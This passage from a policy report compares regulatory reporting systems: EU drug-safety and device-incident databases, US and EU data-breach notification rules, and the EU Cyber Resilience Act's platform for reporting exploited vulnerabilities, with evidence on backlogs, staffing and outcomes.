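The four-month delay is good evidence for tying the reporting duty to a working database. If the law had set a July 2017 start date, companies would probably have sent their reports to a system that could not handle them.

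But the audit could not show how companies would use the database. They downloaded reports from it, tidied them up and resubmitted them as "improved versions", even when they had no new information. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* describes a senior regulator's warning that this was filling the database with duplicates. Duplicates were a problem before the upgrade too, and EMA removed 46,000 duplicate cases in 2011. In 2015 it also took over the search of medical journals for selected substances, so that several companies no longer each filed the same published case.

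### From reports to changed leaflets

EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) lets readers follow a year's reports through to changes in product information (the patient leaflet and the guidance for doctors).

| Stage in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received on marketed medicines | 1,765,581 |
| Individual cases those reports describe | about 1,133,000 |
| Potential signals EMA reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
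| Signals from that review assessed by PRAC | 33 |
| All signals assessed by PRAC, including 27 from national authorities | 60 |
| Signals leading to a recommended change in product information | 26 |

Reports outnumber cases because companies and authorities send follow-ups. Software produced 14,555 statistical summaries from the database, covering 2,799 active substances, and EMA and the national authorities divided them up. EMA's 1,201 potential signals came mostly from this screening, but 27 percent came from medical literature and 4 percent from other regulators. By the end of the year, EMA had closed 894 of the potential signals, was monitoring 99 and was still reviewing 175.

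Of the 60 signals before PRAC, 21 were still open at the end of 2025. Of the 39 completed assessments, 26 (two-thirds) led to new product information for doctors and patients, and 12 needed only routine monitoring. The remaining one, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a full EU review.

These figures show that the triage system works. PRAC assesses about five new signals a month, few enough for a committee to manage, because software and staff have already dealt with nearly everything else. EMA has an advantage over the FDA's device office of the 1990s partly because it has people at several levels, with national authorities sharing the screening and supplying almost half of the confirmed signals.

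Reports that don't lead to a leaflet change can still be useful, so the ratio of 68,000 reports per change is not the number needed to produce one. Many reports concern reactions that regulators already know about, and a large collection of ordinary reports makes an unusual pattern visible. The total of 26 changes also gives equal weight to eyelash growth in patients taking the cancer drug afatinib and the return of hepatitis B in patients taking osimertinib, another cancer drug.

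The figures also don't measure how many hazards the system missed, or whether doctors prescribed differently after reading the new warnings. The number of potential signals EMA reviewed fell from 1,888 in 2020 to 1,201 in 2025, which could reflect better filtering, fewer new problems or less staff time. It is also hard to credit the audited database with any improvement, because the share of signals that led to label changes was 47 percent in 2012–13, before the upgrade, and 43 percent in 2025. However, the earlier figure covers only signals that EMA detected itself.

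Reports also still arrive late. Depending on the deadline, companies sent 80 to 97 percent of their reports on time in 2025, and national authorities sent 71 to 86 percent. EMA began sending automatic notices about punctuality only in December 2025, eight years after central reporting started.

From February 2018, EMA tested an additional duty by having companies monitor EudraVigilance for selected substances and notify regulators of any signals they found. Regulators received 61 separate notices in almost eight years, considered 13 valid and confirmed one. In July 2025 the Commission published rules removing the requirement to send such notices, and the pilot ended. If the duty had covered every substance from the start, regulators might have had far more notices to read for little benefit.

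### EUDAMED and the missing incident module

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since 26 May 2021. Article 87 gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. The AI Act later used the same three periods for serious incidents, though its two-day limit covers different events.

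Manufacturers were supposed to file these reports in EUDAMED, a European database with six modules. Under the original plan, none would become compulsory until all six were ready. After what the consultancy Emergo by UL called "tremendous delays", the EU changed the law in 2024 so that each module could start once an audit had shown that it worked. The auditor of the first four finished in June 2025, and on 27 November the Commission published its notice that they were functional. That notice started a six-month transition under Article 123 of the device regulation (Taylor Wessing, 2026) and made the four modules compulsory from 28 May 2026.

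*Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), from the Austrian regulator BASG, lists the four modules, which cover company registration, device registration, certificates from the bodies that approve devices, and market surveillance by national authorities. None of them covers incident reporting. After the November notice, the law firm Osborne Clarke described the modules for incidents and clinical studies as still under development, and expected companies to keep reporting incidents through national systems. Since each module needs six months' notice, the incident module could not have become compulsory by May 2026, five years after the reporting duty began.

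As with medicines, the duty to report applied before the database was ready. But national reporting makes cross-border patterns harder to see. If a faulty pump causes two incidents in each of ten countries, no single authority sees more than two unless the authorities compare their records. For medicines, the old EudraVigilance already combined such cases while EMA built the new one.

The incident module will also have no period of voluntary use, according to Osborne Clarke. By contrast, companies could use the repository for periodic drug safety reports for more than a year before they had to. Problems like the duplicate drug reports are easier to correct when a few companies cause them than when every manufacturer starts on the same day.

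### Weighing the readiness trigger

A readiness trigger would have helped with some of the FDA's early difficulties, such as its backlog of malfunction reports. It requires a government to write down what a reporting system must do and to pay someone to check that it does. It also gives companies a definite period to prepare their own software, starting only when they know what they are preparing for.

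Tying duties to a working database delays them, and the drug reform shows how easily the delay grows. The law required EMA to draw up a timetable for EudraVigilance but set no final date. Central reporting began nearly seven years after the law was published, and the law itself required only the last six months of that wait. The builder of a late system also saves money and avoids the work of handling new reports, so a trigger can reward slow progress.

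EudraVigilance probably understates this danger because companies had reason to want it finished. Once it was ready, they could send each report to one place instead of to several national authorities. A company facing an entirely new duty would usually prefer the database to be late, and might lobby for a longer specification or a stricter audit. (EU legislators later dropped a proposed readiness trigger for the AI Act.)

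The effect of a trigger depends largely on what it delays. For drug reports, it mainly delayed a new reporting route, while the old one stayed open. For the EU's clinical trials regulation, it delayed the entire law. The regulation entered into force in June 2014 but could not apply until a new portal and database had been built, audited and declared functional, as the trade publication Pink Sheet reported. It applied from 31 January 2022, more than seven years later. EUDAMED's original all-or-nothing design had a similar weakness, because the slowest module delayed the rest.

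A final date would limit the delay, and Congress set a similar one for the FDA's rule on device distributors. But if the date arrives before the system is ready, reports will again go to an office that cannot use them. A temporary route for the most serious cases would reduce that risk, as it did for European medicines.

The main gap in the European audits is that they tested only software, and neither a final date nor a temporary route closes it. EMA's Board chose to have the EudraVigilance audit cover functions such as security, data formats and the capacity to handle more users, but not how many people were available to assess signals or how quickly they should do so. An equivalent audit of the FDA in 1994 could have approved its database and still missed the shortage of analysts. Lawmakers could instead make the duty depend on performance, for example by requiring that the office first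 review every report of a death within a week for three months running. That would better measure remediation capacity, but a government that disliked the duty could postpone it by understaffing the office.

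## Personal data breach notification in the United States and Europe

A personal data breach occurs when an organisation loses information about people, such as bank details or medical records, or lets the wrong person see it. Reports about drugs and devices are mainly for experts, who often have to find a pattern before anyone can act, but a breach notice can go straight to the people whose data leaked, and they can change a password or freeze their credit the same day. American state laws rely mostly on these notices. The European Union requires organisations to report most breaches to a regulator, and to tell the people affected only when the risk to them is high. For health data, American law also requires reports to a federal office. Those reports roughly tripled between 2010 and 2024, while the office's budget stayed flat.

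### Telling customers or telling a regulator

California's breach notification law, the first in the United States, took effect on July 1, 2003. A business must notify Californians if it knows or reasonably believes that an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted personal information. The original law did not require a report to any regulator, so California could impose the duty without first hiring anyone to read reports. The exemption for encrypted data gave firms a reason to encrypt it before a breach.

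In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals posing as customers had obtained records on about 145,000 people. The company first notified some 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to, and notified people elsewhere after officials in other states protested. Other legislatures then passed similar laws, and by 2018 all 50 states had one. Many states now also require a report to a state official, as California has since 2012 for breaches affecting more than 500 residents.

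The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018, two years after its adoption. Under Article 33, an organisation must report a breach to its national data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 34 requires the organisation to tell the people affected, without undue delay, when the risk to them is high. If the organisation decides the risk is not high, the regulator can overrule that decision and order it to tell the people affected.

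Seventy-two hours is often too short to find out how an attacker got in, so Article 33 lets organisations send the details in stages. They must also record every breach, including those they do not report, and regulators can inspect these records. The fine for failing to report encourages defensive reporting, since it can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

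### The effect on identity theft

American states passed their laws in different years, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made this comparison in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using consumers' identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. Their method controls for lasting differences between states and for national trends. Suppose complaints rise from 100 to 110 per 100,000 people in a state without a law, and from 100 to 104 in a state that passes one. If the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend, the law prevented six complaints per 100,000 people.

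Romanosky and colleagues estimated that notification laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. They put the total cost of identity theft at $56 billion in 2005 and attributed up to 35 percent of known cases to corporate breaches. If those cases cost as much as others, the laws would save at most about $1.2 billion a year, a modest share of the total but a large sum for laws that need little public spending.

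The estimate is fragile, however. An earlier draft by the same researchers found "no statistically significant effect", according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* The published article used more years of data, by which time more states had passed laws, and more data makes a small effect easier to detect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, because a letter about a breach may lead someone to check an account and report a theft they would otherwise have missed. That would make the law look less effective than it is.

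Later studies also found small effects from notices to consumers. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, examined breaches and identity thefts from 2005 to 2017 and concluded that the laws slightly reduced identity theft. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, separated the laws by what they required. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier rates of identity theft reports had followed a similar path.

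Kesari found that neither a basic duty to tell consumers about breaches nor a right for consumers to sue had much effect on reports of identity theft. Requiring firms to notify a state regulator as well reduced these reports by about 10 percent. Laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches were associated with a 4 percent increase.

The 10 percent figure is the best evidence that notifying a regulator has an effect beyond that of notifying customers. A state attorney general can demand answers and sue, and several publish the notices they receive, so others can learn from them. But states that added this requirement may also have been more willing to enforce consumer law in general, which could account for some of the estimated effect. The 4 percent increase is harder to interpret. People who receive many unimportant letters may start ignoring them, but the letters could also make people more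 likely to report thefts.

### Customers, courts and investment in security

Breach laws are also supposed to make firms improve their security to avoid the embarrassment and cost of a notice. That depends partly on customers leaving firms that lose their data. In a survey by the research organisation RAND, Ablon and colleagues (2016) found that only 11 percent of people who had received a notice stopped dealing with the company. Many took steps to protect themselves, and 62 percent accepted free credit monitoring. The notices seem to help people limit the damage more than they punish the firm.

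Investors do not punish firms much either. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, found that share prices fell by about 0.6 percent around the announcement of a breach and that the effect soon faded. Lawsuits can cost more. In *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti found that the odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money, and one-sixth as high when the firm had offered free credit monitoring. A firm can therefore reduce its legal risk after a breach by offering credit monitoring, without improving its security.

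Murciano-Goroff (2019) looked for a direct effect on security in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*. The study used the age of a firm's web server software as a rough measure of its care over security, because old software often has known flaws. After California's law took effect, firms based in the state ran slightly newer software than firms elsewhere. The measure covers only one part of a firm's defences, but the result suggests that the law changed behaviour a little.

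The evidence from health care is less encouraging. In 2024 cases, federal investigators often found that an organisation had introduced multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) only after attackers had broken in. These organisations had been under a notification duty for 15 years. The duty may have helped them correct faults after a breach, but the prospect of reporting one had not been enough to make them take a standard precaution.

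### European regulators and the volume of reports

The GDPR's reporting duty began on a fixed date, and regulators immediately received far more reports. By September 2018, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in the United Kingdom, which was then still in the EU, was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach reporting line. Its deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said in a speech that month that about a third of the calls concerned incidents that did not meet the reporting threshold or were not personal data breaches. Some organisations were reporting everything to seem transparent or to protect themselves.

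In *GDPR: One Year On* (2019), the ICO counted about 14,000 breach reports since the law took effect, up from about 3,300 the year before. Of the more than 12,000 it had closed, about 17.5 percent had required the organisation to take action, and fewer than 0.5 percent had led to an improvement plan or a fine.

The ICO did not develop a backlog like the FDA's, because most cases needed little work and it closed them quickly. The reports behind those cases were not necessarily pointless, since an organisation may have fixed a real breach before the ICO looked at it. But the ICO had to read thousands of reports to find the few hundred or few thousand that needed its attention.

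Reporting rates still vary widely between countries. The Dutch and German totals below come from the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2025), and the Irish total from Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

| Country | Period | Breach reports | Reports per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Year to January 2025 | 33,471 | about 190 |
| Germany | Year to January 2025 | 27,829 | about 33 |
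| Ireland | 2024 | 7,781 | about 145 |

Dutch organisations probably report a larger share of their data breaches than German ones do, partly because the Netherlands introduced its own reporting duty in 2016. They are unlikely to lose data more than five times as often. As with device reports, the totals reflect reporting habits as well as failures. About half of the Irish reports in 2024 concerned letters or emails sent to the wrong person.

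European regulators can impose very large penalties after serious breaches, but they can take years to do so. In September 2018, Facebook took only days to report that attackers had exploited a flaw affecting about 29 million accounts. The Irish commission fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €251 million more than six years later, in December 2024. Only €11 million of this was for an incomplete report and poor records of the breach. The rest was for failing to build adequate data protection into the product.

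### Health data reports in the United States

In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which requires hospitals, insurers and other health organisations to notify patients of breaches within 60 days. They must also report breaches to the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) in the Department of Health and Human Services. OCR enforces health privacy rules and laws against discrimination in health care. The notification requirements took effect on September 23, 2009, seven months after the Act became law.

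Under the Act, an organisation must report a breach affecting 500 or more people to OCR when it notifies the patients, and OCR publishes these reports online. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the organisation must also tell the local media. It has until 60 days after the end of the year to report breaches affecting fewer than 500 people to OCR.

At first, organisations had to report only breaches that posed a significant risk of harm, and they judged that risk themselves. Since 2013, OCR's rules have presumed, with a few exceptions, that any improper use or disclosure is a reportable breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that someone has compromised the data.

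The HHS Office for Civil Rights' first report to Congress gave totals for 2010, and its *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* for 2024 shows how much the volume has grown since then.

| | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of breaches affecting 500 or more people | 207 | 663 |
| Reports of smaller breaches | over 25,000 | 74,299 |
| OCR's budget for all its work | $41.1 million | $39.8 million |

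The budget figures are not adjusted for inflation, so OCR's real resources fell considerably. The budget also covers OCR's civil rights work, which has grown too.

OCR copes by concentrating on large breaches. It opened investigations into all 663 that occurred in 2024, but into only two of the smaller ones. This choice is easy to defend because the smaller breaches accounted for more than 99 percent of the reports but only about 0.1 percent of the people affected, an average of fewer than five per report. Most involved paper or electronic records that reached the wrong person, or employees who looked up a relative or co-worker. Spending one hour on each would occupy about 41 full-time employees, a quarter of OCR's staff in 2024.

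The number of people affected is a crude measure of severity. Revealing one patient's HIV status to an employer can do more harm than losing a list of 600 names and addresses. Repeated small breaches can also show that an organisation is careless. In a 2015 review, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that OCR did not enter small breaches in its case-tracking system, so staff could not easily identify repeat offenders. Of the staff surveyed, 39 percent rarely or never checked whether an organisation had reported earlier breaches. OCR announced in 2016 that it would investigate small breaches more widely, but it had only two such investigations in 2024, which suggests that the change did not last.

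Reports of large breaches often lead to corrective action. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* compliance lists 797 reviews that OCR closed in 2024, of which 785 began with a breach report. The organisation took corrective action in 670 of the 797, or 84 percent. Some would have done so without OCR, since a hospital that has just suffered a ransomware attack already knows its security is poor. Still, this is a much higher rate of visible results than the FDA achieved with its device reports in the 1990s.

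In 2024, OCR also closed 785 breach cases and received 742 reports of large breaches, some from earlier years, so the number of open cases probably fell a little. But difficult cases can take more than six years. Plastic Surgery Associates of South Dakota reported a ransomware infection in July 2017 and settled with OCR in May 2024. Providence Medical Institute in California reported a series of attacks in April 2018 and received its penalty in July 2024.

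The largest breach shows that a formal report can add little when a failure is already obvious. In February 2024 hackers attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, and disrupted payments across the country. OCR announced its investigation in March, before Change filed its breach report in July. The report used 500 as a placeholder for the number of people affected, which was eventually estimated at about 192 million.

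Congress had also told OCR to audit health organisations periodically, and these audits could find weaknesses before a breach. OCR began no audits in 2024 because it lacked the money, and its staff were busy investigating failures that had already happened.

### Fifteen years of requests for staff

OCR's long record offers a test of the claim that reports help a regulator get more staff. The HITECH Act requires OCR to send Congress breach figures every year, and OCR has repeatedly cited its workload when asking for money.

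The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* for 2017 reported that total complaints had risen from 12,039 in fiscal year 2011 to 22,617 in 2015, while staffing had fallen since 2010. The office had 167 full-time posts in 2015. A central intake team helped it resolve a record number of cases that year, so better triage made up for some of the shortage.

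OCR's later budget requests were larger. For 2023, it sought a 55 percent increase and 91 more employees, partly to reduce its backlog of complaints, according to Dissent (2022), in *OCR*. For 2024, it asked Congress to almost double its funding. For 2025, it requested 71 more regional investigators and cited a backlog of 8,000 cases of all kinds, according to the industry newsletter Report on Patient Privacy (2025). Congress left the budget at about $39.8 million. In spring 2025, HHS dismissed OCR staff in New York, Chicago, Dallas and California. Melanie Fontes Rainer, who had recently left as OCR's director, said the New York and California offices had done much of the work on health privacy.

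The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Announces Restructuring of Office for Civil Rights* reports that OCR has 116 full-time staff in 2026 and plans to reach 144. The 2025 request listed OCR's staff as both 115 and 163, so some of the apparent decline may reflect different counting methods. The journal also observed that OCR had become much slower to verify large breaches and add them to its public list. That delay weakens the list, which is the only part of the system that can inform outsiders without an investigation.

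More reports did not bring more staff, even though the 2024 total included the largest health data breach on record. Congress may have decided other needs were more urgent, or seen little political benefit in funding an office few voters know. OCR also had few public penalties to cite as results. Its deputy director told auditors that it had imposed civil penalties in only seven cases since enforcement began, according to GAO's *Electronic Health Information* (2022), although it had reached more settlements.

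GAO also found that OCR had no way for health organisations to comment on the reporting process, and recommended creating one. In January 2021, Congress required HHS to consider whether an organisation had followed recognised security practices before penalising it. The requirement rewards prevention without adding reports, though investigators still have to check the organisation's claims.

### The EU's plan to report fewer breaches

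The European Commission has proposed reducing the number of reports. Its *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments to EU digital laws published in November 2025, would require a report to the regulator only when a breach is likely to create a high risk. It would also extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours.

| Risk to people | Report to regulator now | Report to regulator under the proposal | Notice to people affected |
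|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | No | No | No |
| Some, but not high | Within 72 hours | No | No |
| High | Within 72 hours | Within 96 hours | Yes, in both cases |

Organisations would file through a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would build on its platform for reports of software vulnerabilities. A hospital hit by ransomware could then use one form to report the attack under both the GDPR and the EU's cybersecurity law, which may now require it to report to different authorities by different deadlines.

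Supporters mainly want to cut paperwork. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expects the whole package, which also changes rules on cookies and AI, to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. The EU's data protection authorities, which would receive fewer reports, supported the higher threshold and longer deadline in a joint opinion in February 2026. More than four-fifths of the cases in the ICO's early figures for closed cases had required no action, which also supports a higher threshold. Kesari's finding about low-risk breaches gives some support too, although it concerns American laws on notifying consumers.

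Privacy groups oppose much of the package. In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations called it "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". They objected mainly to parts other than breach notification, such as a narrower definition of personal data and changes making it easier to train AI on such data.

There is also a good case against the breach clauses. Today, a regulator can read about a moderate breach, decide that the organisation has underestimated the danger and order it to warn people. Under the proposal, an organisation that wrongly rated the risk as moderate would tell neither the regulator nor the people affected. It would still have to record the breach, but the regulator would see the record only if it had another reason to ask. Patterns would also be harder to find. If the same faulty payroll software exposed a few employees' details at each of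 50 firms, every firm might reasonably rate its breach as moderate, and no regulator would learn that the breaches had a common cause.

A short summary of each moderate breach, filed once a year, would preserve some of this information with little extra work. American health organisations already report small breaches annually. OCR's experience suggests that the EU would need to make the summaries searchable, because an understaffed regulator will probably not read them one by one.

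The proposal had not become law by early November 2026, and Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) pointed out that no duty had yet changed. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), member states agreed on 21 October on their position for negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data, which removes one of the privacy groups' main complaints. The Council also supports longer deadlines and changes to which breaches organisations must report.

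The Council's changes have disappointed some businesses. The Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, called the latest change to the package a step in entirely the wrong direction. In July, Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, had already described the same split over the EU's wider deregulation drive, with industry complaining that it was too slow and digital rights groups that it went too far.

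Under the Commission's text, organisations would keep reporting to their national regulators until the single entry point was working. A delay at ENISA would therefore postpone the single form without interrupting the reports. Companies similarly kept reporting drug reactions to national authorities while EMA finished EudraVigilance.

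## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting vulnerabilities before the duty to fix them applies

The ENISA platform that the Digital Omnibus would extend opened on 11 September 2026. Since that day, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has required makers of software and connected devices to use it to tell the authorities when attackers exploit a flaw in their products. Most of the Act's security requirements, including the duty to fix flaws, apply only from 11 December 2027. The duty to fix will never apply to many products sold before then.

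### What firms must report

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a product or disrupt it. A manufacturer must report one only when it is "actively exploited", meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Flaws that researchers find through good-faith testing do not count. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, for example when an attacker inserts malicious code into the channel that delivers a product's security updates.

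The Act covers most products that connect to a device or network, such as smart locks and baby monitors. It excludes medical devices, cars and some other products that have their own rules. The manufacturer files one report through ENISA's platform, which sends it to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team. That team is normally the one in the country where the manufacturer makes its cybersecurity decisions.

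| Stage | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The deadline for the final report on a vulnerability depends on when a fix or workaround becomes available. A firm that never produces one never owes a final report, although the national team can ask for updates in the meantime.

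Under Commission guidance, a firm need not report exploitation it knew about before 11 September 2026, but it must report any it learns of later, even if the flaw is five years old.

### Fifteen months without a duty to fix

From December 2027, a manufacturer whose product fails the Act's security requirements must correct it immediately, or withdraw or recall it. Until then, the Act can require a manufacturer to report a problem, answer questions, and tell affected users about the problem and any steps they can take to protect themselves. If the manufacturer does not warn users in time, the national team may. But nobody can use the Act to order a patch before December 2027. Other laws partly cover this period, including EU security rules that have applied to many wireless devices since August 2025.

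Fines appear to start late too. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) points out that the penalty article is not among the provisions that took effect early. On that reading, which no authority had confirmed by early September, a firm that ignores the reporting duty faces no fine under the Act until December 2027, when the maximum becomes €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even after 2027, small firms will not be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

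The same literal reading of the dates would also postpone Article 17, under which reporting a flaw does not in itself increase a firm's liability. ENISA already contacts manufacturers under that article about publishing details of fixed flaws, so the authorities do not seem to read the dates that literally.

For older products, the duty to fix vulnerabilities may never apply. Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 must meet the Act's security requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date, but the reporting duty covers all of them. If a company sold a home router in 2024 and learns in November 2026 that attackers are breaking into it, the company must report this and warn its customers. The Act does not require a patch then, and it will not require one in 2028 unless the company has substantially modified the router.

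According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the Commission's July 2026 guidance confirms that manufacturers must keep reporting after support for a product ends, while their duty to handle vulnerabilities lasts only for the support period. This difference makes sense because the owner of an abandoned router can replace it after a warning, even if no patch exists.

The Act's preamble says that firms need enough time to adapt, but doesn't explain why they need less time for reporting than for the main duties. It justifies reporting as a way to give national teams an overview of exploited flaws and help them protect essential organisations. It also says that technical standards should be available before the main duties begin, to avoid bottlenecks among the bodies that assess products. Many of those standards were still drafts in June 2026.

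The order makes practical sense because a firm can appoint someone to file reports much faster than it can redesign its products. Under the Commission's 2022 proposal, reporting would have been due 12 months after the law entered into force and the other obligations after 24. The final law extended these periods to 21 and 36 months.

### The platform's first weeks

The reporting duty had a fixed start date, so a late platform would have left firms with nowhere to file. In June 2026 ENISA told an expert group that the work was on schedule. National teams were testing the platform's functions and checking its security alongside an outside contractor and the EU institutions' security service, according to the European Commission's *Minutes 5th Meeting of the Expert Group* (2026).

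The platform opened on time, but ENISA published some of the details firms needed only shortly before. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published Step-by-Step Single Reporting Platform Instructions on 31 July 2026* (2026), ENISA published filing instructions six weeks before the start and the list of national teams one week before. It did not publish the web address until 10 September, so most firms could not practise on the live system.

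Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, notes that firms cannot connect their own software to the platform, so staff must type each report into an English-only web form. The platform does not yet accept voluntary reports of near misses or of flaws that nobody has exploited. In its tender, worth up to €11 million over four years, ENISA had asked for both mandatory and voluntary reporting in the initial version.

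The platform also miscounted a deadline. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October, says the 72-hour counter sets the due date 48 hours after the early warning. If a firm discovers an attack at 9 a.m. on Monday and files its warning at 11 a.m., the platform will show the next report as due at 11 a.m. on Wednesday, 22 hours before the legal deadline of 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the platform is down, firms should wait to file, though they can contact their national team if the matter is urgent. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page lists an upgrade to version 1.3 on 4 November.

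These faults were inconvenient, but firms could still file the reports the law required. A readiness trigger based on the tender would have delayed those reports until ENISA had also built the voluntary channel, much as EUDAMED's slowest module delayed the others.

ENISA's October guidance gives no count of reports received. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's public catalogue of exploited flaws is a rough guide to how many to expect. It held 1,695 entries on 4 September 2026, about 350 for each year since it began in November 2021. The agency added 19 in the ten days to 4 September, about twice that rate. Europe may receive more reports, because several manufacturers can use the same faulty component and because severe incidents must be reported too. But even 5,000 reports a year would be fewer than the FDA receives about medical devices on an average day.

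The high threshold should therefore prevent the kind of backlog the FDA had. Responding quickly to each report, including at night and on weekends, is harder. It is unclear how many people the national teams have for this. All 27 member states had named a team by launch, but ENISA advises firms to register only when they have something to report, so that identity checks do not overwhelm the teams. A firm can file up to 20 reports before its representative must pass that check.

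Passing reports to other countries also takes staff time. *ENISA's 3 August 2026 Update Says CSIRT Validation Is Not a Precondition* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) describes this as a manual step for the team that first receives the report. If nobody on that team is on duty, teams in other countries will have to wait for the warning. The think tank interface notes that recent laws have also given ENISA several other tasks, including a European vulnerability database. The Act leaves ENISA's extra funding to the EU's normal budget process.

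Many manufacturers are no better prepared. ENISA surveyed 194 organisations in February and March 2026. Most small and medium-sized firms knew about the Act, but few had made practical preparations, according to the EU Retail Platform's *ENISA SME CRA Survey Report* (2026). They were weakest at responding to incidents and managing products after sale, which both reporting and fixing vulnerabilities require. The Act also adds a report to those that EU data protection and cybersecurity law can already require after a single attack.

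### The danger of collecting unfixed flaws

In October 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, dozens of security experts objected to the 24-hour deadline in an open letter, the *Joint Letter of Experts on CRA and Vulnerability Disclosure*. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a running list of software with unpatched flaws. Spies or criminals could steal the list, and governments could use it for their own surveillance. The experts also feared that researchers would be less willing to tell manufacturers about flaws if manufacturers then had to tell governments.

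The experts proposed that firms report a flaw within 72 hours of a fix becoming available, not before. If legislators kept earlier reporting, the experts wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes.

The legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but limited what firms must reveal and who sees it. The early warning can be very short, and the 72-hour notification must give "general information" about the product and the nature of the flaw. Firms provide the full description in the final report, after a fix or workaround exists. Delaying these details may be the best safeguard, because thieves cannot steal what firms have not yet submitted. It is still incomplete, because a skilled attacker who knows which product is vulnerable, and roughly how, can find the flaw much faster.

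National teams can also delay passing a report to other countries, for instance when a fix is expected shortly, under conditions set by a Commission regulation adopted in December 2025. In particularly exceptional cases, such as when wider sharing would create an imminent high risk, ENISA receives only an outline at first. The Act also requires strict security for information about flaws without a fix and limits access to people who need to know. It exempts good-faith research from mandatory reporting, as the experts had asked.

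None of this protects a firm from misuse by the government that receives its report first. That country's team gets the whole notification even in the exceptional cases, and the Act contains no explicit ban on using it for intelligence or offensive operations. Delays also leave other countries unable to defend themselves against an attack they have not heard about. The Commission must assess by September 2028 how the delays have affected the platform.

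The objection is weaker here than for newly discovered flaws, because each vulnerability in these reports is already known to at least one attacker. Secrecy can still stop other attackers from learning about the vulnerability, but it also keeps defenders from responding to an attack in progress.

On average, the number of unfixed flaws on file equals the number reported per day multiplied by the average number of days firms take to fix one. If firms report 350 a year and take 30 days to fix each, about 29 will be unfixed at any time. At 700 a year and 90 days each, there will be about 173. When firms must report flaws before fixing them, slower repairs therefore increase what a thief could gain from the regulator's files. This risk did not arise with late device reports.

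### Does disclosure speed up repairs?

The best-known evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010), which combined records from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, and SecurityFocus, a website that published them. CERT/CC usually told the manufacturer about a flaw privately and made it public after a set period, normally 45 days. Other flaws became public before the manufacturer had any warning. This let the researchers compare how quickly manufacturers released patches before and after disclosure.

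They estimated the chance that a manufacturer would release a patch at a given moment if it had not already done so. Disclosure raised that chance by nearly two and a half times. Suppose a manufacturer has a 2 percent chance of releasing a patch on any given day, which means an average wait of 50 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 5 percent, the average wait falls to 20 days. (The real chances vary over time, so this shows only the size of the effect.)

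Manufacturers also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies selling closed software. The main result held in a second public dataset. The study was observational, so flaws that became public early may have differed from the others in ways that also affected patching. The data come from the early 2000s, before automatic updates and large security teams became common.

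Later evidence is consistent with this. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In 2022 it said that manufacturers had taken an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported to them in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. There was no comparison group, so other improvements could explain the change.

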